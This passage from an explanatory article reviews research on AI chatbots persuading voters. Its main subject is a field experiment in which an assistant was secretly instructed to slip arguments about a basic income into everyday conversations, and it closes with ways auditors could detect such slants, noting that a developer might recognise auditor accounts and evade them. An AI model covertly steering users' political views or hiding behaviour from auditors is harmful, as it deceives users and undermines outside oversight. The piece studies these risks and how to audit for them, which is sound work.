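| Chatbot, users from Meta adverts paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific members | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

An effect of 0.05 percentage points moves one voter in 2,000, so at 5 cents per view, moving one voter costs $100. An effect of 5 points moves one voter in 20, so the campaign has to pay for 20 conversations to move one.

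The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would keep all of its experimental effect in real life, while the video would keep only 1%. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The middle estimate was 14%, which would cut the cost of persuading a voter with YouTube adverts to about $7. The chatbot's effect would probably shrink outside the experiment too, though perhaps by less, because someone who types replies has to pay some attention. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions treat the two methods differently, and the figures don't establish that chatbots are cheaper.

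Newer chatbots are more persuasive. In their later benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots raised support for the same tuition policy by about 20 points immediately after the conversation. If that larger effect lasted as well as the earlier one, each persuaded voter would cost about a third less than in the table.

Persuading voters by chatbot is still hard to scale. The researchers estimated that conversations with all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active US users would win only 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. If an advert reached 130 million Americans and the same share responded, it would win about 57,000 votes nationwide.

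A developer does not face these costs, because its users already talk to its chatbot every day. But they mostly talk about things other than policy, so a developer that wanted to change their views on a policy would have to wait for them to raise it or find a way for the chatbot to bring it up.

### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a developer does this. They built an assistant that could search the web, write code, create images and hold spoken conversations. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled.

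For the first four weeks, the assistant had no instruction about the experiment's main topic, and participants completed tasks such as planning a trip. They could also import their preferences from another chatbot. The aim was for them to get used to the assistant and come to trust it, as people do with a commercial product.

In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups for an experiment on universal basic income. Over eight weeks, participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. At the end, everyone had one more conversation as part of a survey.

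| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Final conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Secretly told to argue against the user's view of a basic income | About autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |
| Single conversation | 632 | Unmodified | Openly persuasive, about a basic income |

In the hidden instruction, the researchers told the assistant to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. It could then mention a basic income in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. If no natural opening came up, it was to say nothing about it. The researchers chose the side at random for people with no view either way.

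The researchers picked a basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up easily in everyday conversations about work and money. But after five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home screen. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen at least one mention. The assistant had raised the subject in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

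Arguments for a basic income were easier to fit into conversations than arguments against it. The subject came up at least once for 65% of people whose assistant supported a basic income, compared with 56% of those whose assistant opposed it.

The table shows how far attitudes moved towards the assistant's side, with 95% intervals where the researchers give them. In the last row, support for a payment of $1,500 a month again counts as a yes vote and anything else as a no.

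| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points on a ballot proposal | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

One open conversation therefore moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of stealth persuasion. The stealth effect was barely distinguishable from zero on the main scale and could not be distinguished from zero on the ballot question. Weekly surveys showed no clear effect at any point and no sign that one was building.

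### Why the stealth effect was so small

Many people in the stealth group never received the message, but this explains only part of the gap between the stealth and open conversations. Assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was 0.034, less than a fifth of that.

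Dividing the average stealth effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51, the share of people who received an argument, gives an effect on those people of about 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from zero to 0.14. This assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on people who never received an argument, which seems reasonable. The average effect was therefore roughly half what it would have been if everyone had received an argument, and the passing mentions were only about a fifth as persuasive as the open conversation.

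Brief mentions contain much less argument than an open conversation. In the typical stealth conversation, the sentences naming a basic income totaled 54 words, while the chatbot wrote 212 words in the open one. A user who wants help with a budget may also give little attention to a remark about welfare policy. Extra mentions did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their views did not move further.

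Fading probably explains some of the gap too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, while some stealth mentions were weeks old. Among the 24% of respondents whose chats offered an opening for the subject in the last day before the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure. That is still well below the open conversation's 0.36, and people who happened to discuss money that day may differ from the rest.

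Both models on the platform could persuade people. In a separate survey experiment, a single conversation about a basic income moved people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media, and a similar hidden instruction moved their views by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later, an effect of 0.10 standard deviations remained. A hidden slant is therefore much more effective when the user is already discussing the subject.

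### What users noticed

Participants in the stealth group were somewhat more likely than the control group to say that the assistant felt biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, about the same as one person in eight answering one point differently.

Velez and colleagues argue that this gives companies a commercial reason to avoid stealth persuasion. More forceful persuasion would be easier to notice, and people rated the open conversation as far more biased. But the stealth group trusted the assistant about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. Participants were paid to use the assistant, so the experiment can't show how many paying customers would have left. They had also consented to a study that might expose them to persuasive information,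 which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

### What the experiment leaves open

Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in an election. Few people have firm opinions on the topic, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. Payment kept people using the assistant, and the added news story and suggested topics gave it more chances to persuade them. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarising issue or in a prominent election.

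Other features of the study may have made it harder for the assistant to sway participants. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to persuade, as a determined company could. They also did not steer the assistant towards biased sources, as generative engine optimisation does. Participants had used the assistant for only a month beforehand, while many people have used ChatGPT for years.

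The largest gap in the evidence concerns voters who ask about politics themselves. A voter who asks what a rent cap would do gets a whole answer on the subject, which is closer to the paid discussion of social media than to a passing remark in a conversation about a household budget. In the three-minute conversations that Aldahoul and colleagues set up, a hidden instruction to argue a side raised the effect by 10.6 percentage points. The field experiment is therefore good evidence that slipping politics into other conversations works poorly, but it provides much less evidence about slanted answers to political questions.

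Velez and colleagues reply that such questions are rare. On their platform, 1,501 of 202,521 conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterms, or 0.74%. That is still nearly one for every two participants, although a few enthusiasts may have held most of them and payment may have increased the total. The researchers also expect people who raise politics to be the most engaged and therefore the hardest to persuade. The trials so far offer only limited support for this, since people interested in politics were not clearly harder to persuade.

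### Whether a small effect is reassuring

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, argues against alarm. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says it is harder to get people's attention and then change views they already hold. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon adds that people are sceptical of political messages and find reasons to discount information they dislike, whether it comes from a newspaper or a chatbot. The low reply rate to campaign chatbots and the field experiment both support the point that attention is hard to get.

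That argument is weaker when a voter asks the question. The owner of the Kalamazoo Beacon did not have to interrupt anyone, because ChatGPT presented the site to people who had asked about the race. People who ask are already paying attention to the answer, and may not know it contains a political message to discount.

Small effects can also decide close elections, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a ballot measure would fail by 504,000 votes to 496,000. If half the voters use the same slanted chatbot and it moves 1% of them from no to yes, 5,000 people switch and the measure passes by 501,000 to 499,000. If only a tenth of voters use that chatbot, 1,000 people switch and the measure still fails. The 1% matches the field experiment's best estimate, which is uncertain and comes from paid users.

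The evidence supports Simon's conclusion that chatbots are unlikely to transform elections through mass persuasion soon, but it doesn't rule out an effect in a close contest, especially a local one where voters have few other sources of information.

Simon is more worried that people could lose trust in election results if they come to believe that politicians are using AI to interfere, even when little interference has happened. Exaggerated claims about persuasive chatbots could add to that loss of trust.

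### How an audit could detect a slant

A covert instruction can affect people's views only by changing what a chatbot writes, so Velez and colleagues suggest that outside observers could detect one by regularly sending the same questions and checking whether the answers become more political. The questions should include everyday requests about money or work as well as political ones, because an instruction like theirs takes effect mainly in conversations that aren't about politics.

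Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 1,000 everyday requests each week, and it normally mentions a basic income in two of its answers. A developer then adds an instruction like the one in the experiment, and the chatbot starts to mention it in 3.4% of conversations, or 34 of the 1,000. No individual user would find a single mention strange, but the auditor would see a seventeenfold increase. An auditor who didn't know the subject in advance would have to count mentions of many policies and allow for some to rise by chance.

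An auditor cannot tell which side a chatbot takes by counting mentions alone. In the field experiment, the assistant argued for a basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it, so an average of all its answers might show little lean. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare the answers given to test accounts with different political views. The accounts would also need some history, because a developer could apply the instruction only to users whose views the chatbot had already learned.

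The auditor also has to work out why the answers changed. Cen and colleagues found that models change gradually and sometimes suddenly, often without an announced update. If several rivals' chatbots change in the same week and start citing the same new page, the change probably came from the web. If only one chatbot changes, and the change remains with web search turned off, the developer has probably altered the model or its instructions. Either pattern would give journalists or regulators a specific question to ask the company, though neither proves intent.

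An audit through the programming interface could miss the change if the developer made it only in the app. A developer could try to recognise the auditor's accounts and give them ordinary answers, so auditors would do better to use accounts that look like those of real users. If a chatbot has been slanted since its release, the auditor has no earlier, unslanted answers to use as a baseline and would have to compare its answers with those of rival chatbots or with an independent list of the relevant facts.
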